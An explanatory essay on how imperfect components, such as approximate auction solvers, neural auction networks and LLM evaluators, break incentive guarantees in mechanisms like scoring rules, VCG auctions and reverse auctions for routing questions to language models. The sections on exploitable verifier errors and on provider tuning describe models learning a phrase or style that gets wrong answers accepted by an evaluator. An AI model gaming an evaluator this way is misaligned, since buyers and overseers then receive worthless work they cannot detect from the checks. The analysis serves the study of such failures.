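# How imperfect model components break incentive guarantees in composed AI pipelines

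## Incentive guarantees and how component errors enter them

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports into outcomes and payments. Examples include an auction, which uses bids to determine a winner and a price, and a contract that pays a weather forecaster more for accurate forecasts. People who hold useful information often have a reason to distort it, so designers look for rules that remove that reason. Sometimes they can prove that a participant who cares only about the payment does best by telling the truth. Computer scientists have related theorems about checking procedures, under which a cheat will almost certainly fail to get a false claim accepted.

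These theorems assume that the rules are carried out perfectly. In practice, some part of the system has to work out who won the auction, record whether it rained, or judge whether an answer is right. That part may be an approximation algorithm, a language model, or a tired person. We call any such part a component if other parts rely on its output. Components make errors, and the proofs usually don't cover what happens when they do.

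### Truthful, proper and sound

Suppose a seller takes sealed bids for a painting and sells it to the highest bidder for the amount of the second-highest bid. The painting is worth £100 to Anna. Her bid affects whether she wins, but if she wins, she pays the highest rival bid. If that rival bid is £80, she gets the painting for £80 by bidding £100 or any other amount above £80. If she bids less than £80, she misses out on a £20 gain. If the rival bid is £120, she can win only by paying £120 for something worth £100 to her. So bidding £100 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever her rivals do. A mechanism is *truthful*, or incentive compatible, if no participant can gain by misreporting.

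Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems pushed weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier proposed asking for a probability and penalizing it by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest version, now usually called the Brier score, a 0.7 forecast of rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's own version adds the matching penalty for the probability of no rain, which doubles every figure, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). On that scale, the ten real forecasts in Brier's paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting a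 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

Honesty pays under this rule for a reason that takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is p, and announces r, expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and no choice of r changes it. The second is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well, as is the case here.

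A scoring rule can have intuitive appeal without being proper. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the linear score, which pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever then happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting that belief, but 0.6 from claiming to be certain of rain.

The risk with a checking procedure is that it accepts a false claim. Suppose Bruno, who is colour-blind, holds two balls that feel identical, and Clara says that one is red and the other green. Bruno puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Clara whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, Clara is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

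Bruno is the *verifier*, the component that accepts or rejects claims, and Clara is the prover. Bruno's procedure is *complete*, meaning that an honest prover defending a true claim succeeds with high probability, and *sound*, meaning that he rejects a false claim with high probability whatever a dishonest prover does. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, built the theory of interactive proofs on these two requirements. The exact thresholds hardly matter, because a procedure that accepts true claims two times in three and false ones one time in three can be made as reliable as anyone likes by repeating it and taking the majority result.

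### What the proofs take for granted

The argument for the auction assumes that the auctioneer ranks the bids correctly and keeps Anna's bid from influencing her price. The argument for the Brier score assumes that the rain gauge works. The argument involving Bruno assumes that he remembers whether he swapped the balls and that his face doesn't reveal it. An *oracle* is a component that a proof treats as a black box and usually assumes will answer correctly.

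A component's errors can weaken an incentive guarantee when its output becomes another component's input or determines someone's payment. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu et al., 2025) describes such a system for students who review each other's homework. A language model reads a student's review and converts it into agreement, disagreement or no opinion on a list of points, and a proper scoring rule then scores those values against the instructor's. The classical theorem about proper scoring rules applies to the values, but students write sentences, so their incentive to write honest reviews also depends on how the model converts those sentences into values.

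### How much an error can cost

A simple bound covers all such arrangements, provided that one can say how far the errors move people's payoffs. Fix one participant and hold everyone else's behaviour constant. Let U(a) be the expected payoff from action a when every component works perfectly, and V(a) the expected payoff with the real components in place. Suppose that the two never differ by more than δ, for any action the participant could take. Write h for honesty and d for some deviation from it. Then

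V(d) ≤ U(d) + δ ≤ U(h) + δ ≤ V(h) + 2δ.

The first step holds because the errors may raise the deviation's payoff by up to δ. The second follows from the ideal theorem that honesty is best under U. The third holds because the errors may also lower the honest participant's payoff by up to δ. So no deviation gains more than 2δ. A mechanism is *ε-truthful* if no participant gains more than ε by misreporting, so this one is ε-truthful with ε = 2δ.

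The idea has several names. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) use the term γ-incentive compatibility in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, and Lu and colleagues use the term ε-approximately proper scoring rules. Balcan and colleagues also use the same step for a different purpose. They estimate payoffs from samples, show that each estimate is within some distance of the truth, and conclude that the estimated gain from lying is off by at most twice that distance.

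To use the bound, we convert a component's error rate into a δ. If the component errs with probability at most q on every possible report, and an error can change the payment by at most B, then δ is at most qB. When a payment depends on several components, their contributions to δ add up in the worst case. For example, if payments lie between 0 and 1, ten components that each err 1% of the time can together shift expected payoffs by as much as 0.1.

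How much 2δ matters depends on a deviation's *margin*, the amount a participant loses by it under the ideal rules. If a deviation has margin m, honesty still beats it by at least m − 2δ under the real rules, so errors can make a deviation attractive only if its margin is 2δ or less. For example, if every lie loses the participant at least £10 under the ideal rules, honesty remains the best choice when errors shift payoffs by less than £5.

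The guarantee is much weaker for forecasting because, by the algebra above, the margin of a misreport of size Δ is Δ², which is very small when Δ is small. Take δ = 0.01, which a component that errs one time in a hundred can produce when penalties run from 0 to 1. The bound then does not rule out misreports with Δ² up to 0.02, or Δ up to about 0.14. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.70 might do best to announce 0.84. To guarantee that nobody gains by straying more than 0.01 from their true belief, the designer would have to keep δ at or below 0.00005.

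The expected score of any strictly proper rule peaks at the truth, and if the curve is smooth, its slope there is zero, as with the Brier score. A small misreport therefore lowers the expected score very little. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the loss for small misreports is about Δ²/(2p(1 − p)). This loss is larger than under the Brier score, especially when p is near 0 or 1, but it is still quadratic in Δ. Rules that are proper but not strictly proper give a weaker incentive. Gneiting and Raftery describe the zero-one score, which rewards a forecaster if the outcome judged most likely occurs. Someone who believes the probability of rain is 0.6 expects the same score for announcing 0.51 as for announcing 0.99, so an error of any size can determine which one scores higher.

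Larger payments do not protect an incentive guarantee against component errors. Multiplying every payment by ten multiplies the margin by ten, but it also multiplies the payment error caused by a wrong reading by ten, so the ratio between them stays the same. Larger payments can still outweigh a temptation from outside the mechanism, such as a bribe or the wish to save effort.

However, 2δ is a pessimistic upper bound. The gain from lying reaches it only when errors lower the payoff from honesty and raise the payoff from some particular lie, both by the full δ. An error that shifts every payoff by the same amount changes nobody's behaviour. Suppose the rain gauge misses one rainy period in ten, regardless of the forecast. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, the chance that the gauge *records* rain is 0.63, so 0.63 is now the best forecast to announce. Announcing 0.7 instead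 raises the expected penalty by (0.07)², or about 0.005. The rule therefore rewards predicting the gauge's reading rather than the rain itself. The error shifts expected penalties by as much as 0.07, so the general bound would allow a gain of 0.14 and a report 0.37 away from the forecaster's belief. The actual distortion is much smaller because the effect of the error changes only gradually with the report.

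### Errors that people can aim at

Many components output only yes or no, and they can be wrong in two ways. A verifier's *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its *false negative rate* is the share of right answers it rejects. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers used in training language models, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the case where the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. The verifier then accepts a right answer with probability one minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer with probability equal to the false positive rate. The difference between these probabilities is 1 for a perfect verifier and shrinks to one minus the sum of the two error rates for an imperfect one.

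A verifier with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10% accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The gap is 0.7, so a right answer still earns more on average than a wrong one, before counting effort. But suppose that acceptance pays 1 and that finding the right answer costs the participant 0.75 in effort. With a perfect verifier, working nets 0.25 and bluffing nets 0. With this verifier, working nets 0.05 and bluffing nets 0.10, so the participant does better by bluffing.

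Errors of this sort are *random*, meaning they do not depend on any feature of the answer except whether it is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with *systematic* errors, which depend on the question and the answer, for instance on a keyword or on how close a wrong number is to the right one. Random error rates stay the same however participants behave, but systematic error rates can change as participants learn to trigger or avoid the errors. An error is *exploitable* when it depends on a feature of the answer that the participant can learn to produce. If a verifier is less accurate on one topic, for example, participants who cannot choose the topic cannot exploit that weakness.

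Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of the wrong answers in a test set. If those errors are random, a model that submits a wrong answer gets it accepted one time in fifty. If the accepted answers are instead the ones that contain a certain phrase, the measured error rate is still 2%, but a model that has learned to include the phrase gets wrong answers accepted every time and avoids the effort of finding the right ones.

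Repetition is the standard way to fix an unreliable check, but it works only when the errors are random rather than exploitable. In the example of Bruno and the balls, suppose Bruno has a one-in-twenty chance of misremembering what he did in each round. If he requires twenty correct replies out of twenty, an honest Clara now passes only about 36% of the time, so the test is no longer complete. He can restore completeness by accepting sixteen or more correct replies. An honest Clara then passes 99.7% of the time, while a dishonest Clara, who is still guessing, passes about 0.6% of the time. More rounds would improve both figures.

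But suppose one ball has a scratch that Bruno has never noticed. Clara can tell the balls apart by the scratch even if they are the same colour, and she will answer correctly in every round. Bruno ends up convinced of something false whether they play twenty rounds or twenty thousand, because each round repeats the same mistake.

### Why the average is the wrong number

People usually judge a component by its average performance on a sample of ordinary inputs, but the guarantees must hold in the worst case. Soundness has to hold whatever the dishonest party does, and the 2δ bound needs a δ that covers every action open to the participant.

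Worst-case errors are often rare enough to ignore in physical systems that no one is manipulating, but they may not be in a mechanism, because participants tend to choose actions whose errors favour them. A participant looking for the best response compares actions by their actual payoff, which is the ideal payoff plus the error, and picks the highest. Among actions with similar ideal payoffs, that is the one with the most favourable error. The participant needs neither malice nor an understanding of the component, and can find this action by trial and error as long as the payments provide feedback.

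Finding a wrong answer that the verifier accepts does not take much searching. Suppose each wording of a wrong answer has a 1% chance of being accepted, and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same wording. Someone who can try 300 unrelated wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then keep using it. If the verifier's errors were instead drawn afresh on each attempt, the search would find nothing reliably reusable, because a wording accepted once would still have only a 1% chance of being accepted the next time.

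Definitions of approximate truthfulness differ in whose private information they average over. Balcan and colleagues distinguish guarantees that average over everyone's private information, including the participant's own, from guarantees that hold for every participant whatever their own information and average only over the others'. Under the first kind, an average gain from lying of 0.001 could mean that one participant in a thousand gains 1 and so has a strong reason to lie. An even stricter kind of guarantee, like the one for the second-price auction, holds for every combination of private information. Balcan and colleagues do not try to estimate guarantees of this kind because, they argue, samples from a distribution cannot be used to estimate a quantity that does not depend on the distribution.

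Even the intermediate kind is hard to check by testing, because a small change in a bid can cause a large change in payoff. One of their examples is a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. A bidder values the item at 1, and the sampled rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85. An honest bid of 1 wins and earns nothing. Suppose a tester looks for profitable lies by trying bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The first four lose against every rival, and the last is the honest bid, so the test finds no gain from misreporting. But a bid just above 0.85 beats every rival in the sample and earns almost 0.15.

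## Auctions with an approximate solver or an unreliable evaluator

In a *combinatorial auction*, bidders offer prices for bundles of items. For example, a phone company may want the radio licences for two neighbouring regions together or not at all. The auctioneer looks for the set of bids with the highest total that sells no item twice. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It stays NP-hard even if each bidder wants just one bundle, as Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham explain in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. An auctioneer with many items may therefore have to settle for a solver that finds a good allocation rather than the best one.

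### The VCG payment rule and its proof

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to such sales. Each bidder reports their value for every bundle. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, then charges each bidder for the harm they cause the others. That harm is the total value the others could have had without that bidder, minus the total value they get. With only one item, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

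Let o be the chosen allocation, vᵢ(o) its true value to bidder i, and Rᵢ(o) the total value that the other bidders report for it. Let hᵢ be the highest total the others could have had without bidder i. Bidder i pays hᵢ − Rᵢ(o), which leaves a payoff of

vᵢ(o) − (hᵢ − Rᵢ(o)) = [vᵢ(o) + Rᵢ(o)] − hᵢ.

Bidder i's report can't change hᵢ, so the bidder wants the allocation that maximizes the bracketed term. That term is the allocation's total value, counting bidder i's true values and everyone else's reported values. If bidder i reports honestly, the auctioneer maximizes this same total, so no lie can do better. This last step requires the auctioneer to find the exact optimum. If the solver sometimes misses the best allocation, bidder i may be able to get a larger total by lying.

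### What a greedy solver changes

Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B together at 10 and has no use for either alone. Bidder 2 values A at 9, and bidder 3 values B at 9. The best allocation gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total value of 18. But the auctioneer uses a greedy solver, which accepts bids from highest to lowest and skips any that conflict with one already accepted. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 gets both items, the total value is 10, and bidder 2 gets nothing and pays nothing.

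Suppose bidder 2 bids 11 for A. The solver serves that bid first, skips bidder 1 and gives B to bidder 3. The others' total value would have been 10 without bidder 2 and is now 9, so bidder 2 pays 1 for an item worth 9 and gains 8. With an exact solver, bidder 2 would have gained the same 8 by bidding honestly.

A bidder can gain at most the solver's shortfall from the optimum by lying. If bidder i is honest, the payoff is the bracket the solver achieves on the honest bids, minus hᵢ. If bidder i lies, the payoff is the bracket of the resulting allocation, minus the same hᵢ. That bracket is at most the largest possible one, so the gain is at most the difference between the largest possible bracket and the one the solver achieves on the honest bids. In the example, the shortfall is 18 − 10 = 8, and bidder 2 gains all of it. The general bound of 2δ shrinks to δ here because a solver can fall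 short of the optimum but cannot exceed it, so its errors can lower an honest bidder's payoff but cannot raise a liar's payoff above what honesty would have earned with an exact solver.

This bound is reassuring only if the shortfall is small in money. A solver that gets within 1% of the optimum in a £1 billion auction could still leave one bidder with £10 million to gain by lying. Theorists can prove only much weaker guarantees for fast solvers. The best greedy ordering that Lehmann and colleagues found guarantees 1/√k of the optimum for k items, and they show that no fast algorithm can guarantee substantially more unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. For 100 items, the guarantee is a tenth of the optimum, though greedy solvers usually do much better.

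An approximate solver can also make honest bidders lose money. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, one bidder offers 10 for A, another offers 19 for A and B together, and a third offers 8 for B. Their solver ranks bids by price per item, so it accepts the bid of 10 first, rejects the bid of 19 (9.5 per item) because A is taken, and then accepts the bid of 8. Without the first bidder, the solver would have accepted the bid of 19, so the first bidder is charged 19 − 8 = 11 for an item worth 10. That bidder would have done better to bid 9 and lose.

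Unlike ordinary cheating, a lie of this kind helps the bidder only if it leads the solver to a better allocation, as judged by the liar's true values and the others' reports. This is because VCG payments tie each bidder's payoff to the total value. Bidder 2's lie raised the total from 10 to 18. But bidders usually have to bid without seeing the rival bids, and a lie that helps against some rivals does harm against others. If a fourth bidder values A at 10.5 and bidder 2 still bids 11, bidder 2 takes A from someone who values it more, pays 10.5 for an item it values at 9, and lowers the total from 19.5 to 18.

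### Which solvers keep the auction truthful

Nisan and Ronen (2011) proved in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that nearly all inexact solvers, not only crude ones, make VCG auctions untruthful. They call a solver *reasonable* if, whenever only one bidder has any use for an item, that bidder gets it. They showed that a combinatorial auction that combines VCG payments with a reasonable but inexact solver is not truthful. For a large family of cost-minimization problems, such as buying a route through a network from the owners of its links, an auction with VCG payments and an inexact solver can be truthful only if the solver's result is arbitrarily far from the best one on some inputs.

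Each bidder's payoff equals the total value, so if the auction is truthful, no single bidder can improve the total by changing their report. Several bidders might still be able to improve it by changing their reports together. Nisan and Ronen's proof rules this out by changing the bidders' values one at a time, each time raising the value a bidder places on their share of some better allocation. Truthfulness limits how the solver can respond at each step, and these limits lead to a contradiction unless the solver was already choosing the best allocation among all those it ever produces.

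The remaining class of solvers is called *maximal in range*. Such a solver finds the exact best allocation on a restricted list that is fixed before anyone bids. The VCG proof still holds, with the list in place of the set of all allocations. The simplest example sells everything as a single lot to whoever values it most. This is truthful, but in the auction above it gives both items to bidder 1 for a total of 10. If bidder 1 stays away, either bidder 2 or bidder 3 gets both items and has no use for one of them.

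Better lists exist for some problems. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, studied the sale of many identical items. With n bidders, they split the stock into n² equal lots plus a remainder and search only allocations of whole lots. The search is fast, and the best allocation it can find is worth at least half the true optimum. For bidders who submit a short list of quantities and prices, they get closer by letting up to t bidders receive any quantity they asked for and giving lots to the rest. This achieves a fraction 1 − 1/(t + 1) of the optimum. Getting within 10% takes t = 9, and the solver then has to try every group of up to nine bidders, so running time grows quickly with precision. They also proved that no mechanism with VCG payments can avoid such steep growth unless P = NP, although ordinary algorithms for the same problem, which don't have to ensure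 truthfulness, do avoid it.

Another option is to keep the greedy solver but charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won, as Lehmann and colleagues do. In the auction with bidders 1, 2 and 3, bidder 1 wins and pays 9, since any lower bid would have ranked below the other two. Bidder 2 could still win A by bidding 11 but would now pay 10 for an item worth 9. Bidding honestly is again the best choice, although the items still go to bidder 1 and the total value is still 10. The rule works if each bidder wants a single bundle and if offering more money for fewer items never turns a winning bid into a losing one.

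Lehmann and colleagues show that once a bidder is interested in two different bundles, no payment rule makes truthful bidding optimal with the greedy solver. Suppose a rival bids 10 for A, and Dana wants either B alone or the pair A and B. The solver ranks bids by price per item, so Dana gets the pair if she bids more than 20 for it, and otherwise gets B. If the pair is worth exactly 20 to her, she must be indifferent between the two outcomes, or she could gain by misreporting her value when it is close to 20. The extra charge for the pair must therefore equal 20 minus her value for B, which is 20 if B is worth nothing to her and about 10 if B is worth just under 10. But the charge cannot depend on what she reports about B, since she would then report whatever made it lowest, so the same charge would have to equal both 20 and about 10, which is impossible.

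Randomness can get around some of these limits. Dughmi and Roughgarden (2014), in *Black-Box Randomized Reductions in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, proved that for a broad class of allocation problems, any problem with a sufficiently good approximation algorithm also has a mechanism that comes equally close to the optimum and is *truthful in expectation*. Under such a mechanism, honesty gives the highest payoff on average over the mechanism's own random choices. Their construction randomly perturbs the problem by a small amount. The approximation algorithm must be able to get as close to the optimum as desired with a moderate amount of computation, and general combinatorial auctions have no such algorithm.

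### Letting bidders correct the solver

If bidders lie only to steer the solver towards better allocations, the auctioneer can let them steer it openly. In Nisan and Ronen's *second-chance mechanism*, each bidder reports their values and submits an *appeal*, a short program that suggests a different set of bids to feed to the solver. The auctioneer runs the solver on the reported bids and on every suggested set, then keeps the allocation that is best according to the *reported* values. Payments follow the VCG formula.

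Bidder 2 can now report 9 for A and attach an appeal asking the auctioneer to try the solver as if the bid were 11. The appeal produces the allocation worth 18, which beats 10, so bidder 2 wins A and gains the same 8 as before. If the fourth bidder is present, the appeal still produces an allocation worth 18, but the honest bids produce one worth 19.5, so the auctioneer ignores the appeal and bidder 2 avoids the loss that lying would have caused.

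The resulting guarantee is weaker than truthfulness. Nisan and Ronen show that if appeals get enough computing time, a bidder who has studied only the solver always has an honest report and appeal that do at least as well as any lie the bidder knows of, though a better lie may exist that the bidder has not found. A bidder who could predict the other bidders' appeals might also lie to make those appeals work better. Nisan and Ronen considered this unlikely, but they stressed that nobody had tested the method and that experiments should check whether people bid honestly under it.

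The incentive to lie may also be too small to matter. A bidder who doesn't know the rival bids cares about the average gain from lying. Averaging the shortfall bound over those bids limits this gain to at most the solver's average shortfall. If a solver finds the exact optimum 99 times in 100 and otherwise misses by £1 million, no lie gains more than £10,000 on average. *Average-case analysis of VCG with approximate resource allocation algorithms* (Vorobeychik and Engel, 2011) derives a bound based on average performance, illustrates it with combinatorial auction data, and argues that state-of-the-art solvers essentially eliminate the incentive to lie. It also proposes a sampling technique that makes a profitable lie harder to compute.

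That conclusion is compatible with Nisan and Ronen's theorem, which establishes that someone can profit by lying in some situation, but not by how much. I think the average-case argument is the better guide to behaviour for a well-studied solver and ordinary bidders. However, it has to hold for each bidder separately, because a bidder with unusual demand may face a larger average shortfall than the overall figure.

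### Auctions learned by neural networks

A seller who wants to maximize revenue rather than total value faces a further problem, because nobody knows the best truthful auction for several items. The exact answer is unknown even for two items and two bidders, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to act as auctions. In RegretNet (Dütting and colleagues, 2019), one network turns bids into an allocation and another turns them into payments. Training pushes revenue up on simulated bids and penalizes *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting while everyone else's bids stay the same. If regret is never above ε, the auction is ε-truthful.

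Measuring a bidder's regret requires finding the bidder's most profitable lie, which for ten items consists of ten numbers. The usual method starts from random lies and adjusts each one step by step to raise the bidder's payoff. If the search gets stuck on a mediocre lie, it underestimates regret and makes the auction look more truthful than it is.

You et al. remeasured the regret of several published auction designs with a better search for each bidder's best lie. For each item, they tried 1,000 possible values while keeping the bidder's reports on the other items honest, then used the best lies as starting points for the search. The table gives their results for three bidders and ten items, with each bidder's value for each item drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Regret is averaged over 10,000 test cases. RegretFormer and ALGnet are successors of RegretNet.

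| Design | Regret with the original search | Regret with the better search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's regret rose about seventyfold. Its original evaluation started from a single random lie, while RegretNet's used 1,000. RegretFormer also reports the highest revenue, but that figure assumes honest bids, and its bidders have good reason to lie. ALGnet's original regret figure of 0.0016 was too low to be possible, because the best lie about a single item gained 0.0022 on average.

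Even an accurate estimate of average regret does not establish ε-truthfulness for every bidder. But regret also overstates the incentive to lie, because it is calculated as if the bidder knew every rival bid and could pick the best lie against them, which is seldom possible in a sealed auction.

Some researchers try to prove properties of trained networks instead of searching for profitable lies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes tools that certify a bound on regret after training, so far in restricted settings. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports full verification of its small single-item RegretNet auctions, using only the allocation network and discarding the learned payments. It suggests that three or more bidders might need much more training. *Opening the Black Box of Neural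 Auction Mechanisms* (2026) alters the internal features of a trained auction network and observes how allocations, payments and incentives change. This can reveal how an auction goes wrong, but it does not certify that no profitable lie exists.

A more robust approach is to put the network where its mistakes cannot affect incentives. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) does this for social media feeds that mix advertisements with ordinary posts. An ad's chance of a click depends on what surrounds it, so whole feeds have to be compared, and there are too many to compare them all. The network proposes a short list of promising feeds without seeing any bids. An exact search then picks the best feed on the list, and advertisers pay VCG prices computed over the same list. This is a maximal-in-range solver with a learned range. Poor proposals lower the total value, but no advertiser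 gains by lying. In simulations, the method produced more total value than earlier learned designs, under which misreporting could gain an advertiser more than 10% of its payoff.

The proof for this design still assumes that the formula that predicts clicks is correct. If the platform overestimates an ad's click rate by a factor of two in every feed, it counts each pound of that advertiser's bid as two pounds of value. The advertiser then does best by bidding half of what a click is worth. The exact search and the bid-blind network don't prevent this, because the error is in how the platform measures value, not in how it searches for the best feed.

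### Paying language models on an evaluator's verdict

Measurement errors are harder to avoid when what is being sold is work. Suppose a company wants to send each of its questions to the language model that will answer it well at a reasonable cost. The providers know more about their models' strengths than the company does. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) let the providers compete for each question in a reverse auction, in which sellers bid for a buyer's job.

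The buyer announces the value V of a correct answer and commits to an evaluator that will judge the winner's answer. Each provider reports its cost and the probability that the evaluator will accept its answer. A provider's score is V times this probability minus the cost, and the provider with the highest positive score wins. Let H be the runner-up's score, or zero if that score is negative or there is no runner-up. The winner receives V − H if the evaluator accepts its answer and pays H if the evaluator rejects it. Losers receive nothing.

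A provider that has cost c and believes its answer will be accepted with probability g expects to gain Vg − c − H from winning and nothing from losing. So it wants to win exactly when its true score, Vg − c, is above H. Reporting that score achieves this whatever the others bid, by the same reasoning as for Anna and the painting. Chen and colleagues call this truthfulness in the space of scores. Only the score affects the outcome, so the auction gives providers no reason to report g and c accurately as long as the resulting score is correct. With V = 10, for example, the auction treats a provider that reports 80% and a cost of 3 exactly like one that reports 70% and a cost of 2.

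The theorem assumes that learning the rival scores would not change a provider's belief about its own chance of acceptance. This may be false, because high rival scores could mean that the question is easier than it looked or that the evaluator is lenient. Chen and colleagues prove that if learning the scores would shift the provider's belief by at most δ, no lie gains more than Vδ. This is because a lie matters only if it changes whether the provider wins, and the shift in belief changes the value of winning by at most Vδ while the value of losing stays at zero. If V = 10 and beliefs could shift by at most five percentage points, a lie could gain at most 0.5.

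### Honest bids about the wrong thing

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and two providers each have a cost of 2. Provider X answers correctly 90% of the time, but the evaluator accepts 70% of its answers. Provider Y answers correctly 60% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 90% of its answers. Both know their acceptance rates and bid honestly. X's score is 7 − 2 = 5 and Y's is 9 − 2 = 7, so Y wins.

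Welfare, meaning the expected value of the answer minus the cost of producing it, is 6 − 2 = 4. With X it would have been 9 − 2 = 7. X cannot fix this by exaggerating, because to win it would have to report a score above 7, and it would then face H = 7 and lose 2 on average. Both providers do best by bidding honestly, but their honest bids reflect how the evaluator will respond instead of the quality the buyer wanted to know about.

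Y's expected payment is 9 − 5 = 4, so Y makes an expected profit of 2 and the buyer gains 2. In general, the buyer's expected gain is H plus V times the difference between the winner's success rate and its acceptance rate, which here is 5 + 10 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 2. Competition protects the buyer by raising H. If Y were the only bidder, H would be zero and the buyer would lose 3 on average.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the welfare lost in this way. An intermediate step of their proof bounds the loss by V times the sum of two gaps: the gap between believed acceptance and true success for the provider that should have won, and the same gap for the provider that did win. In the example this gives 10 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 5, against an actual loss of 3. Their final bound is

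2VL(M₁ + M₂),

where M₁ is the typical size of the evaluator's error, M₂ is the typical size of the providers' errors in predicting the evaluator, and L is the steepest slope of the curve that converts a model's ability into a success rate. For the commonly used logistic curve, L is ¼. Errors are measured on the ability scale, where an error of 0.5 would turn a 73% chance of success into about 82%. If both errors have that size and V = 10, the bound is 5, half the value of the task. So it guarantees little unless the errors are small.

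The final welfare bound also assumes that the evaluator's error has the same distribution for every provider, which excludes the case of X and Y. Under this assumption, a provider that is more often right is also more often accepted, and the best one always wins when costs are equal and providers predict the evaluator correctly. The same is true of the random errors described in the previous section. To rank Y above X, an evaluator must treat their answers differently for reasons other than correctness, perhaps because Y writes more confidently. The truthfulness theorem and the intermediate bound cover such an evaluator, but the final bound does not.

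### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues first simulated five providers competing for a task worth 20, where the best two differed by only 0.44 in true surplus. They compared providers that bid based on their chance of being accepted by the evaluator with naive providers that ignored its distortions and bid based on their true success rates. As they made the evaluator noisier, welfare fell sharply with the naive providers but stayed close to the best achievable level with the others. With other kinds of error, naive bidding can produce higher welfare, as in the example with X and Y, where it would have selected X.

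The next experiment used RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs for 11 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Small neural networks stood in for the providers, predicting from the question alone whether each model would answer correctly, and another network served as the evaluator. The auction achieved the highest average quality across a range of budgets on all six sets of questions. It beat the best rival method by about three percentage points on a set of programming problems, but by only 0.03 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

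In a third test, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judged answers to mathematics and programming questions. The researchers blended the judge's score with the correct verdict, varied the judge's weight from 0 to 1, and accepted answers with a blended score of at least 0.5. The auction lost the least welfare at every weight. But if the judge's scores run from 0 to 1 and the correct verdict counts as 0 or 1, the correct verdict determines the outcome whenever the judge's weight is below 0.5, so only weights of 0.5 or more test the effect of a fallible judge.

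None of these experiments tested the incentives. The simulated providers followed bidding rules the researchers had chosen, and none searched for a profitable lie or changed its answers to get a better evaluation. The results support the claim that sellers' predictions can be used to route questions well, but the argument for honest bidding depends on the theorem.

### When providers tune their output to the evaluator

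The theorem concerns what providers report and treats their chances of acceptance as fixed, but a real provider can change those chances. With V = 10, a winning provider gains 0.1 per task for each extra percentage point of acceptance, even if no more of its answers are correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that providers may optimize for the evaluator rather than for what the user needs.

Some tuning would help the buyer. Suppose X finds that the evaluator rejects its correct answers because they are too terse. X spends an extra 0.5 per task on fuller explanations, which raises its acceptance rate to 98%. Its score becomes 9.8 − 2.5 = 7.3, so it beats Y, and welfare rises from 4 to 6.5.

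But the same payment rule rewards a provider that drops quality altogether. Suppose provider Z runs a model that costs 0.5 and is right 10% of the time, but has learned a style that the evaluator accepts 95% of the time. Against the original X and Y, Z scores 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 and wins with H = 7. Z makes a profit of 2 per task, the buyer loses 1.5, and welfare is 0.5, even though every bid is still honest. If a second provider copies Z, H rises to 9 and the buyer no longer loses money, but welfare remains at 0.5 because the added competition only changes how the buyer and the winning provider split it.

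The evaluator's errors do more damage here than the solver's did in the VCG auction. Bidder 2 could profit from the greedy solver's mistake only by making it choose an allocation with a higher total value, because VCG payments tie the bidder's payoff to that total. Z's payoff depends on the evaluator's verdict, so Z can profit from a wrong verdict without producing anything of value.

Tuning also undermines the welfare bound, because an error rate measured on ordinary answers does not apply to Z's answers. The gap between acceptance and success is 0.85 for Z and 0.2 for X, which makes the intermediate bound 10.5, more than the task is worth. The auction also tends to select the provider the evaluator overrates most. If ten providers have the same costs and success rate but different acceptance rates, the one with the highest acceptance rate wins every time, even if nobody has deliberately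 tuned anything.

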